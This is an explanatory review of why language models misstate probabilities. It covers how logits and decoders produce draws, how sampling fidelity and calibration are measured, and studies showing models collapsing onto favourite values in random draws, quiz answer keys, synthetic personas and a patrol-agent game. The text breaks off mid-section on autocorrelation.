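# Why language models misstate probabilities and fail to reproduce target or human response distributions

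## How a language model produces probabilities, and how they are measured

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Software picks one piece at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their replies by repeating these steps.

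Researchers also use language models for tasks that themselves involve probability, such as drawing random values, generating synthetic data with a fixed mix of attributes, standing in for survey respondents, and judging how likely something is. Drawing values and imitating respondents both involve a target distribution, which is the set of probabilities that the outputs are supposed to follow. This distribution may come from the prompt or from measurements of people. Sampling fidelity is how closely the frequencies of the model's answers over many draws match the target distribution.

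Language models often reproduce target distributions poorly. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, for one outcome from a distribution that gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. They sent the request 200 times and got A every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it wrote 0.70 and 0.30.

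### Tokens, logits and the draw

The pieces of text are called tokens. A token may be a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark, and a model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. For a given context the network computes one raw score per token, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

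Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy customer-support system with four candidate tokens. Logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37 after the exponential. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

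Only the differences between logits matter, because a constant added to all of them cancels out. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, makes the same point by describing logits as log-probabilities up to one shared constant. For two tokens A and B it follows that

$$\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B} = z_A - z_B$$

so the gap between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between the two tokens.

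If the weights, context and numerical conditions stay fixed, the network computes the same logits every time. Chance comes from the decoder, the software around the network. The decoder lays the token probabilities end to end along a line of length 1, takes a number between 0 and 1 from a pseudo-random number generator, and selects the token whose stretch of the line contains that number. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at the line. *Heads or Tails* (2025), a formal treatment of a language model that simulates a coin, describes the sampling function as a deterministic function of the probabilities and an outside random number.

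According to *DiFR* (2025), most modern inference engines select tokens with the Gumbel-max trick. They add independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each logit and select the token with the largest total, so each token is chosen with exactly its softmax probability. *DiFR* also reports that small numerical differences in the logits can change the selected token even when the random seed is the same. This can make a run hard to reproduce, but rounding errors are far too small to make a 70/30 coin produce 200 identical answers.

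### What a 70/30 coin requires

A deterministic network can therefore, in principle, simulate a biased coin that gives A 70% of the time and B 30%. It has to give A a logit that is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than the logit of B, and leave almost no probability for any other token. A random number below 0.7 then produces A, and any other number produces B. If 10% of the probability goes to other tokens, such as the opening word of an explanation, the ratio of A to B is still 7 to 3, but A turns up only 63% of the time.

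A fairly small gap between two tokens' logits makes one token much more likely than the other. A gap of 0 gives a fair coin, a gap of 2.2 gives 90/10, and a gap of 4.6 gives 99/1. The decoder divides every logit, and so every gap, by a temperature setting, which these figures assume is 1. Across their targets, Jang and colleagues found gaps of 3.75 to more than 16 between GPT-4o's top two tokens. A gap of 14 corresponds to odds of about 1.2 million to one. In practically every run of 200 flips, a coin with those odds will land on the same side all 200 times, however good the random number generator is.

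Training determines how large the gap is. A base model is trained only to predict the next token of text. An instruction-tuned model, such as GPT-4o, is a base model that has been further trained to follow instructions, a stage called post-training.

### Four ways to get a probability out of a model

The most direct method is to read the token probabilities, either by running a model whose weights are public or through a provider's interface that reports them. This avoids sampling noise because no answers are sampled. However, several strings can express the same answer, such as "Heads", "heads" and "It's heads". *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) therefore defines the probability of an answer as the sum over all the strings that express it. A number such as 0.4731 may also take several tokens, whose probabilities are multiplied to get the probability of the whole number.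 *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) arranges every valid number in a prefix tree, which gives the probability each token should have, given the tokens before it.

Probabilities are harder to measure in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) point out that the working may already have determined which value the model will give. Because token probabilities read after that point reflect only the choices still open, if any, Gu, De and colleagues rely mainly on the answers that the models return.

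Counting answers over independent requests avoids the problem. The experimenter sends the same prompt many times, with no shared memory between calls, and tallies the answers. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, made 1,000 such calls for each model and distribution, each asking for exactly one number. Since every call starts from the same text, the answers are independent draws from one fixed distribution. When the answer is a single token with no working before it, each answer's share of the tally converges on its token probability. The method needs only the model's answers, so it works with any product, but it requires many calls and leaves some sampling noise.

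In batch generation, the model writes the whole list in a single call. Zhao and colleagues also requested 1,000 values this way. Batch generation measures something different from independent requests, because every value becomes part of the context for the next one. After a run of As, the probability of B can rise to compensate. A batch may therefore have the right overall frequencies even though no single step was a 70/30 draw. For example, the sequence AABAAABAAB repeated a hundred times is 70% A but contains no randomness.

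Finally, one can ask the model to state a distribution, such as "A: 70%, B: 30%", or its confidence that an answer is right. The model generates these numbers the same way it generates any other text, so they need not match the token probabilities of A and B. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) also treats self-reported numbers and probabilities over language as different measurements.

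The choice of measurement method can reverse a conclusion about whether a model can reproduce a given probability. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told models a coin's bias in the prompt and compared three ways of measuring their probabilities. The token probabilities for heads were far from the given bias. The models came much closer when they listed 30 flips or wrote out the distribution.

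### Scoring the error

For outcomes that are simply different from one another, such as A and B or five survey options, the usual measure is total variation (TV) distance. With $p$ for the model's distribution and $q$ for the target,

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|$$

TV runs from 0, a perfect match, to 1, no overlap. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) equivalently describes it as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. For the 200 As, TV is ½(|1.00 − 0.70| + |0.00 − 0.30|) = 0.30. The score can look small even when, as here, the model never produces B.

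TV takes no account of how far apart two outcomes are. If the target is always 5, a model that always answers 6 and a model that always answers 60 both score 1. For numerical targets researchers therefore often prefer the Wasserstein-1 distance,

$$W_1 = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} |\hat F(x) - F(x)|\,dx$$

where $\hat F(x)$ is the share of the model's values at or below $x$ and $F(x)$ is the share that the target prescribes. One can picture it as the amount of probability that has to move, multiplied by the distance it has to travel. The two models above score 1 and 55. Because $W_1$ carries the units of the variable, Baldelli and colleagues divide it by the distance between the target's 5th and 95th percentiles before they compare one distribution with another.

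Both measures have a noise floor when they are computed from a finite number of draws. In 200 draws, a perfect 70/30 sampler misses the expected 140 As by about five on average, which is a TV of 0.026, so a score of 0.03 on this test is not evidence of a fault in the model. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so four times as many draws halve it, but any error in the model's own probabilities does not shrink.

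The floor also rises with the number of possible outcomes, which can make a score very misleading. A perfect sampler that draws 200 whole numbers uniformly from 1 to 100 has an expected TV of about 0.27, because 200 random draws will almost never cover 100 outcomes evenly. That is close to the score for the complete collapse on the coin. In the study by Meister and colleagues, 30 true draws from the human answer distributions differed from those distributions by 0.115 on average, compared with 0.278 for the best model that wrote 30 answers in a list.

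Arabi and colleagues correct for this by reporting excess TV, which is the measured TV minus the expected TV of a perfect sampler with the same number of draws. For the 200 As, excess TV is about 0.27. The correction is approximate because a model that answers A every time has no sampling noise, so its true TV is the full 0.30. When there are few enough outcomes, computing their exact probabilities avoids sampling noise altogether. Arabi and colleagues did this for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on 27 targets with at most 12 outcomes and found a median TV of 0.37.

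Statistical tests answer a yes-or-no question instead: could a perfect sampler plausibly have produced these draws? The chi-square test does this for categories. It compares each observed count $O_k$ with the expected count $E_k$:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_k \frac{(O_k - E_k)^2}{E_k}$$

An example in Penn State's *Lesson 16* tests whether a sample of 53 women and 47 men fits a student population that is 60% female. The chi-square statistic is 49/60 + 49/40 = 2.04, below the 5% significance cutoff of 3.84, so the sample is consistent with that population. The 200 As, with expected counts of 140 and 60, give a statistic of 85.7, well above even the stricter 1% cutoff of 6.63. For continuous values, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the largest gap between the observed and expected cumulative frequencies, which MathWorld's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test* calls the D-statistic, with a critical value for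 that sample size.

Papers usually report the result of either test as a p-value, the probability that a perfect sampler would deviate from the target at least as much as the model did. Zhao and colleagues fail a model when the p-value is below 0.01, and Gu and colleagues use 0.05. The number of draws matters more than the threshold. A coin that lands heads 72% of the time would usually pass a test against a 70% target with 200 draws and almost always fail it with 10,000. A pass rate is therefore hard to interpret without the sample size, and a failed test does not show whether the error was large.

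### Sampling fidelity and confidence calibration

"Calibration" has two meanings in the literature. Baldelli and colleagues use it for sampling fidelity, the match between a model's output probabilities and a target distribution. More often it means confidence calibration. A model is calibrated in this sense if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

The two properties call for different behaviour. A request for a coin flip has no correct answer, so a faithful model has to vary its replies. When asked for the capital of Australia, a model with a 70% chance of being right in answering "Canberra" should give that answer every time and attach 70% confidence to it. Answering "Sydney" in three requests out of ten would only add mistakes. Having one property also doesn't guarantee having the other. A model could simulate coin flips perfectly and still attach 99%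 confidence to every wrong answer, and a model with well-calibrated confidence could return heads in 200 flips out of 200.

Measuring confidence calibration takes many questions with known answers. The standard score is expected calibration error (ECE). The experimenter sorts $n$ answers into bins by confidence, then compares the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence there:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

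where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$. The Brier score works answer by answer, with $c_i$ for the confidence and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both, but a low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence figures are useful. Suppose a model gets 60% of its answers right and attaches 60% confidence to every one. All the answers fall into one bin, accuracy equals confidence, and the ECE is zero. But the confidence figure is useless for deciding which answers to check, because right and wrong answers carry the same number. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, and Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, both warn about this case.

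A second model, also right 60% of the time, might give 90% confidence to half its answers and 30% to the other half, and be right at exactly those rates. Its ECE would also be zero, but its Brier score would be 0.15, compared with 0.24 for the constant model. Wang and colleagues and Finlay and colleagues also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The constant model's AUROC is 0.50, the same as guessing, and the second model's is 0.81.

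## Asking for one random value at a time

Independent requests are the clearest test of how faithfully a model samples from a distribution, because the model can't adjust an answer to make up for earlier ones. In an early study, *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023) prompted ChatGPT-4 and Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, for uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. Neither the 510 numbers from ChatGPT-4 nor the 200 from Codex were close to uniform.

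For open models, the researchers read the token probabilities directly instead of sampling. They prompted each model with the start of a list of random numbers, containing up to ten genuine draws, and computed how likely each two-digit number was to come next. They tested four sizes of LLaMA, Meta's family of base models, and Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned version of the smallest. The largest models had low error when the prompt contained many examples. In a harder task, which required short sentences from a toy grammar with fixed word probabilities, every model struggled to do better than a randomly chosen distribution.

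Most later studies took the examples away. Their prompts state the target and ask for one value, and the models usually do badly.

### Eleven models and fifteen distributions

Zhao and colleagues' audit used 1,000 prompts per target. Each prompt gave a distribution and its parameters and instructed the model to reply with only the number. The models were GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2, Qwen3-32B and Mistral Small 3.2. The fifteen targets ranged from a 70/30 draw between 1 and 0 to heavy-tailed distributions such as the Cauchy, in which extreme values are fairly common.

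Ten of the eleven models failed on every distribution, and Llama 4 Scout passed only on the 70/30 draw. The models therefore passed one of 165 tests, while a perfect sampler would pass about 163 at the 1% threshold. The same models did a little better in batch generation, with a median pass rate of 7%.

Wasserstein-1 distance measures the size of the errors. On the 70/30 draw, a model that always returns 1 scores about 0.30, give or take noise in the reference sample. Six models scored 0.31 or 0.32. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 had smaller errors, at 0.12 and 0.18, but still failed.

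For a uniform number between 0 and 1, a perfect sampler would score about 0.01 with this many draws, and a model that always answers 0.5 would score 0.25. Eight models scored between 0.15 and 0.20, and the other three did worse than always answering 0.5. For the standard normal distribution, always answering 0 would score 0.80, and the models' scores ranged from 0.27 for GPT-4o to 0.83 for Llama 4 Scout. So some models vary their answers, but over far too narrow a range or around the wrong values.

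### Favourite numbers

Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o 200 times for a uniform random whole number from 1 to 100 and got 42 in 78% of calls. When asked for a number from 1 to 10, it returned 7 in 97% of calls, and when asked to flip a fair coin, it answered heads 85% of the time. They then gave the 1-to-100 request to five other models, 200 times each. The last row gives rough expected values for a perfect sampler.

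| Model | Most frequent number | Share of calls | Different numbers returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |
| Perfect sampler | any | about 3% | about 87 |

GPT-5.4 is much closer to uniform than the others, though it still returned 73 several times too often.

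Forbidding the most common answer does not help much. When instructed not to pick 42, GPT-4o complied in all 200 calls but returned 37 in 52% of them. Another number is still far more likely than the rest when the first is excluded, so one number with an unusually high logit does not explain the collapse.

Gu and colleagues found that reasoning models also return some values too often. They made 1,024 calls per target to Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro, and all four failed to reproduce uniform digits, uniform numbers between 0 and 1, and the standard normal distribution. The answers bunched at 7, at 42 and around the middle of the range. Gu and colleagues suspect that 7 and 42 are common in training data, which is plausible, but they did not test it. With its written reasoning turned off, Qwen3-8B returned 42 every time when asked for a number from 1 to 100.

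Reasoning doesn't fix the problem because the model still has to produce a random number. Jang and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to follow the textbook procedure, which is to write down a random number *u* between 0 and 1, then return the option whose interval contains *u*, as a decoder does. For the 70/30 target, A covers the interval from 0 to 0.7. GPT-4o applied the rule correctly, but its values of *u* were not random. They ranged from 0.23 to 0.65, so it answered A in all 200 calls.

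On other targets the model did not apply the rule. For a skewed choice among five options, its answer matched the option given by its own *u* only 20% of the time. Gu and colleagues published a similar case from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no generator to call. The summary of its reasoning describes an internal generator that returns 3, but the model answered 8.

### The order of the options

Some preferences depend on where an option appears in the prompt. Gu and colleagues asked for a uniform choice from "left, right, up, down, fire", and the answers favoured "up". When they changed the order to "up, down, left, right, fire", the answers shifted to "left" and "right". The third option did well in both lists, and a fixed preference for the word "up" cannot explain the shift.

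Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, separated the effect of the word from the effect of its position. They took eleven pairs of words, such as "sun" and "moon", described a coin that gives each word 50% of the time, and ran every pair in both orders. Averaged over the two orders, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned "sun" in 98% of calls, so the word mattered more than its position for this pair. With "cat" and "dog", the model mostly returned whichever word came first.

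They also tracked one word from each pair. Across all the pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned that word 75.5% of the time when it came first and 62.6% when it came second. Qwen 3 favoured the first position much more strongly. A test that uses only one ordering therefore mixes a model's preference for a word with its preference for a position, so testers should rotate the options.

### How answers change with the requested probability

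GPT-4o takes the requested probabilities into account even when it favours one answer, but they only determine which answer it repeats. In a control by Jang and colleagues, it gave 200 As for a 70/30 target, then 200 Bs when they swapped the two figures.

The logits show the same pattern. Without any target in the prompt, the gap between the logits of GPT-4o's top two options was 6.5, or odds of about 665 to 1. Adding the 70/30 instruction should have reduced the gap to 0.85, but it rose to 14.75, or odds of about 2.5 million to 1.

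Yang and Zhang prompted models to return 1 with probability *p* and 0 with probability 1 − *p*, making 100 independent calls at each value of *p*. If a model followed the prompt, its share of ones would match *p*. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 1 in 2 of 100 calls at *p* = 45%. Its share of ones stayed near zero up to *p* = 50% and then jumped to nearly 100%, even at the highest available temperature. Seven other models showed the same jump. The sampling error with 100 calls is about five percentage points, far too small to explain it.

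The step also overrides preferences for particular words. At exactly 50%, Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly favored "sun". When Yang and Zhang lowered the requested probability of the first word to 49%, the model returned the other word in every call, for all eleven pairs.

The two-option results fit well with the model naming the most likely option instead of choosing at random, but only some of the three-option results do. Yang and Zhang fixed the probability of "1" at 40% and varied the probability of "2", leaving the remainder to "0". When "1" was the most likely option, five models returned it almost every time. But when the target was 50% for "0", 40% for "1" and 10% for "2", the share of "0" ranged from 0% in one model to 100% in another. Preferences for particular digits or positions may have determined the results in that case.

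Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to return 1 and 5 with equal probability and never 2, 3 or 4. It avoided the forbidden numbers but also never returned 5.

The same problem appears when the model has to work out the probability itself. Yang and Zhang described a task from gene sequencing, in which a short piece of RNA matches two genes equally well. So far 1,000 pieces have matched only gene A and 1,500 only gene B, so assigning ambiguous pieces to A 40% of the time preserves the proportions. Five models worked out the 40% strategy in all 100 runs, but assigned the piece to A in almost none of them. Repeating this over a real data set would inflate the count for the more active gene and reduce the count for the other.

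Their game examples are weaker evidence. In one, two players each pick heads or tails, and the model wins if the picks match. It has $1.50 at stake when it picks heads and $1 when it picks tails, so the best mixed strategy is heads 40% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 again produced a step, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 gave irregular curves. However, the prompt described a one-time game, and against an opponent who plays optimally, heads and tails have the same expected payoff. Neither choice is therefore a mistake, and always choosing tails loses money only if the opponent can predict it.

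### Cases where models come close

*Simple distribution approximation*, a forum post from the 2024 winter cohort of the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program, reports much better results for two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The prompt stated the percentage of answers that should be A, for example 80%, and that the user would query the model 100 times independently. It also included the start of the reply, so the model only had to add the letter. The token probability of A rose roughly in line with the requested percentage, and GPT-4 followed it more closely than GPT-3.5. The curve was slightly S-shaped, but much more gradual than the step in other tests.

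It is unclear why GPT-4 did so much better than GPT-4o, since both the models and the prompts differed. Telling the model about the 100 queries may help, because it makes clear that the percentage applies to the whole set of answers. But when Jang and colleagues tried seven alternative prompts on GPT-4o, including one that listed the model's own frequencies over 200 earlier runs, the best result only lowered the mean TV over five targets from 0.52 to 0.43. The obvious next step would be to run the forum prompt on the newer models, which none of these studies did.

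The forum post also describes a variant that numbered the queries. A model could then hit 80/20 exactly without randomness, for example by answering A to queries 1 to 80 and B to the rest. Neither model hit the target exactly, because neither chose the same rule in every call.

A model can score well on one target by luck, because a moderate lean towards one option will always match some target. In the tests by Jang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct came within a TV of 0.02 of the 70/30 target but missed a fair coin by 0.41. Llama 4 Scout's single pass may also be luck. The 70/30 draw was the only choice between two options among the fifteen distributions, and the same model badly missed a nearly even split between men and women in another test by Zhao and colleagues. Swapping the two probabilities would be an easy way to check.

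GPT-5.4 is another exception. For the 70/30 target, Jang and colleagues found that it gave its more frequent answer in 77% of 200 calls, compared with 100% for GPT-4o. Assuming that this answer was A, the chi-square statistic is 4.7, so GPT-5.4 would fail a test with a 5% threshold but pass one with a 1% threshold. In a separate run the error was larger, with a TV of 0.13, and GPT-5.4 would have failed both tests.

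### What the pass rate depends on

With 1,000 draws, a collapsed model, which gives the same answer nearly every time, fails at any reasonable threshold. When Zhao and colleagues recomputed their results with thresholds of 5% and 0.5%, no model's pass rate for independent requests changed.

Thresholds and sample sizes matter more when the errors are moderate. Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *UNPREDICTABENCH*, built a benchmark of 448 problems that combines a small sample with a very lenient test. Some problems name a distribution. Others describe a random process in words, show a short program whose output is random, or ask for a shuffled list. The researchers send each problem to the model 100 times and compare the answers with 10,000 draws from the true distribution, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The score, KS@100, is the share of problems on which the test does not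 reject the model's answers:

$$\mathrm{KS@}N = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l}\mathbf{1}\left[p_i \ge 0.0001\right]$$

Here $l$ is the number of problems and $p_i$ is the p-value for problem $i$ with $N$ draws.

A model can pass under this rule despite large errors. With 100 answers and a threshold of 0.0001, the test rejects a model only if its cumulative frequencies differ from the true ones by at least about 22 percentage points at some value. A model that returned A 90% of the time when the target was 70% would usually pass. The audit by Zhao and colleagues uses 1,000 draws on each side and a threshold of 0.01, so a gap of about 7 points is enough to fail. A 20% pass rate on the benchmark and a 0% pass rate in the audit may therefore reflect equally poor sampling.

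Even so, no model passed more than a third of the problems. With reasoning turned off, Nemotron-3 Super 120B, an open model from NVIDIA, did best, with a KS@100 of 32.6%. GPT-4o scored 23.9%, DeepSeek-V3.2 21.7%, GPT-5.4 15.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 4.7%. Phi-3.5 Mini and Qwen3.5-35B were near the bottom, at about 3%. It is unclear which model came last, because Abaskohi and colleagues give two scores for Ministral-3 3B, 1.35% in the text and 15.41% in a table.

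Some of the larger models did poorly at shuffling lists. The lists had at most five items, and the score depended only on which item came first. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 0%.

Pass rates depend heavily on the number of draws. Every model scores 100% with a single draw, because one plausible value is never enough to fail the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed on 98% of the problems with two draws, 34% with twenty and 5% with a hundred, because larger samples made the same errors easier to detect. The same caution applies to Zhao and colleagues' finding that the error of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 drifted upwards as the researchers added independent calls. Each call is unaffected by how many others there are, so adding calls can only reveal an existing bias.

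Abaskohi and colleagues also tested four models with reasoning turned on, leaving out the shuffling problems and a set of real-world scenarios. KS@100 rose by 1.0 point for Nemotron-3 Super, 3.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.3 for Qwen3-32B. It did not change for Qwen3.5-35B, which tended to repeat one number as its final answer. The numbers it mentioned while reasoning were closer to the targets. With twenty values per problem, they passed on 47% of problems, compared with 17% for its final answers. So the model considered a wider range of values while reasoning, but lost that variety when it chose a final answer.

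The results show no clear trend from older to newer models. GPT-5.4's answers are far less concentrated than GPT-4o's in the tests by Jang and colleagues, but GPT-5.4 scores lower than GPT-4o on UnpredictaBench. The tasks differ, and a model may handle a short list of stated probabilities better than a distribution it has to infer from code. The newest models in any of these studies are GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the results do not cover models released in late 2026.

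### Quizzes, synthetic people and security patrols

Biased draws cause problems wherever someone relies on the mix of answers rather than on any single one. For example, if the right answer on a multiple-choice test is usually C, students can score well without knowing the subject. Zhao and colleagues had six models each write 1,000 medical questions, one per call, and told them to spread the correct answers evenly over A, B, C and D.

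| Model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.6% | 46.8% | 35.1% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.2% | 32.9% | 42.9% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.9% | 28.2% | 36.8% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.8% | 35.6% | 31.5% | 11.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 28.6% | 42.3% | 22.7% | 6.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.5% | 27.7% | 54.6% | 13.2% |

All six models put too few correct answers at D. GPT-OSS-120B put the correct answer at C in 55% of its questions. Gu and colleagues also saw a strong bias towards C in Gemini models, but their prompt did not ask for an even spread, so it shows a default tendency rather than a failure to follow instructions.

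In a second test, Zhao and colleagues had the same six models write descriptions for an image generator, each of a person in a coat. The prompt set targets for gender and ethnicity, taken from US census figures, and for height and coat colour. The target was 49.5% men, but GPT-4o produced 75% and Llama 4 Scout 2.8%. GPT-4o described no Hispanic people, against a target of 20%, and made 33.5% of its people Asian, against a target of 6.5%. Llama 3.3 70B made 96% of the coats green, although the target was an equal share for each of seven colours.

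The failure was less obvious for height. The prompt specified a normal distribution with a mean of 169 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. The averages were only 2 to 4 cm too high, but the standard deviations ranged from 0.9 to 5.6 cm, so very short and very tall people were almost absent. An image collection built from these heights would leave out many of the people it should represent, even if each picture looked reasonable on its own.

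The prompt also included a sample answer, a Hispanic woman of 165 cm in a blue coat, which may have pushed the models towards or away from those traits. Having to match four targets at once could also have added to the errors. To check the second possibility, Zhao and colleagues asked five of the models for each attribute separately. Only one of the 20 tests passed, with DeepSeek-V3.2 producing 51.9% men. Several models became more extreme. GPT-OSS-120B went from 21.3% men to 0.2%, and Llama 4 Scout produced women in all 1,000 calls.

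The consequences are worse when an opponent can study the pattern. Gu and colleagues set up a patrol agent that inspects one of four servers, A to D, on each request, while an attacker who has watched its past choices attacks one of them. The attack succeeds unless the agent inspects that server. If $p_i$ is the probability that the agent inspects server $i$, the attacker does best to choose the server with the lowest $p_i$ and succeeds with probability

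$$1 - \min_i p_i$$

The four probabilities add up to 1, so the lowest is at most 25%. The agent's best defence is to inspect all four equally often, which limits the attacker's chance of success to 75%.

The prompt told the model to select each server with equal probability so that an attacker could not exploit it. Gu and colleagues made 1,024 independent calls to each of three models. The attacker's success rate was 96.6% against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared with 75% if the servers were inspected evenly. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected B or C in more than 99% of calls.

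## Asking for many values in one reply, or showing earlier draws

In batch generation, each value depends on the ones before it, so the probability of the whole list is a product of conditional probabilities:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{prompt},\, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Researchers can create the same dependence across separate calls by copying earlier answers into each new prompt. Gu and colleagues call this sequential sampling.

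### How a list corrects its own totals

Suppose the target is 70% A and 30% B, and nine of the first ten values are A, two more than expected. The network computes the next logits from a context that includes those ten values. If it has learned that Bs tend to follow a surplus of As, it gives B a higher logit than it did at the start of the list.

A hypothetical rule shows how strong this effect can be. If a model normally gives A a probability of 0.7 but lowers it by 0.1 for each A above the expected count, a surplus of two lowers the probability to 0.5. The next draw then reduces the surplus from 2 to 1.8 on average, and each later draw removes about a tenth of what remains. If the draws were independent, the surplus would stay at two on average and shrink only as a share of the list.

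Self-correction can also hide a large bias. If the model gave A a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.7 at the start of the list, that probability would fall back to 0.7 once the list had around two extra As. The surplus would then stay near two, which hardly matters in a list of 1,000. The same bias would produce about 200 extra As over 1,000 independent requests.

Gu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro drew digits from 0 to 9 with close to uniform frequencies when the prompt listed all its earlier draws. When the prompt gave only the last draw, the frequencies were still strongly biased, which makes sense because one digit does not show which others are under-used. Even with the full history, Qwen3-32B still favoured certain digits, and Gemini's draws from a normal distribution improved but did not match the target.

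In the audit by Zhao and colleagues, the eleven models passed 18 of 165 tests in batch generation, compared with one for independent requests. GPT-4o was the best, passing on 40% of the distributions, followed by Kimi K2 with 20%. The median model passed on one of the 15 distributions (7%), and Qwen3-32B, Mistral Small 3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B passed on none. Eleven of the 18 passes were on the three simplest targets, which were the uniform distribution, the standard normal and the 70/30 draw.

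On the 70/30 draw, GPT-4o's list had a Wasserstein-1 distance of 0.00004 from the target, while a thousand genuine random draws would have a distance of about 0.01 on average. A single list could be this close by luck, but self-correction would routinely produce lists this close.

A model can match the target distribution for one variable and still get its relationship to another variable wrong. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Kimi K2 and Gemma 3 27B for 1,000 pairs of normally distributed values with a correlation of 0.5. In batch generation, all three models passed the test for the second variable alone but failed it when the researchers kept only pairs with a positive first variable.

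### Correction and drift in longer lists

A genuine sampler's error shrinks as the list grows. Zhao and colleagues tested whether this holds for language models by asking DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 for lists of 50 to 2,000 values, with the standard normal and the 70/30 draw as targets. The error fell at first, then began to rise, and it rose steadily in lists of more than 1,000 values.

They divide this curve into two parts. Let $\mathcal{E}(N)$ be the expected Wasserstein-1 distance for a list of $N$ values, and $N_0$ the shortest length tested. Correction is the largest improvement on the shortest list so far, and drift is the rise since the lowest error:

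$$\mathrm{Corr}(N)=\max_{n\le N}\bigl(\mathcal{E}(N_0)-\mathcal{E}(n)\bigr), \qquad \mathrm{Drift}(N)=\mathcal{E}(N)-\min_{n\le N}\mathcal{E}(n)$$

It follows that

$$\mathcal{E}(N)=\mathcal{E}(N_0)-\mathrm{Corr}(N)+\mathrm{Drift}(N)$$

For example, if the error is 0.20 at 50 values, falls to 0.12 at 300 and reaches 0.25 at 2,000, the correction is 0.08 and the drift is 0.13.

The equation holds for any series of errors, so it describes the curve without explaining it. The correction term also includes the decline in sampling noise, which would appear even if each value were independent of the earlier ones. Drift is more informative, because a perfect sampler's expected error never rises. Zhao and colleagues attribute drift to exposure bias, in which a model conditions on its own earlier errors and adds to them. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately, and the curves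 cover only two models and two targets.

Models also miscount their own output. When Gu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for 1,024 numbers, the length of the list varied widely between runs and sometimes exceeded 10,000 values.

### Correct totals in a predictable order

A list of 1,000 coin flips that alternates between heads and tails contains 500 of each, so its TV distance from a fair coin and its chi-square statistic are both 0. But anyone who knows that the flips alternate can predict every flip after the first.

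The problem shows up when we count pairs of neighbouring flips. A fair coin produces HH, HT, TH and TT 25% of the time each. The alternating list is about half HT and half TH, with no HH or TT, so its TV distance from a fair coin over pairs is about 0.5.

Autocorrelation measures this kind of dependence at any distance. It is the correlation between each value and the value $k$ places later, where $k$ is the lag:

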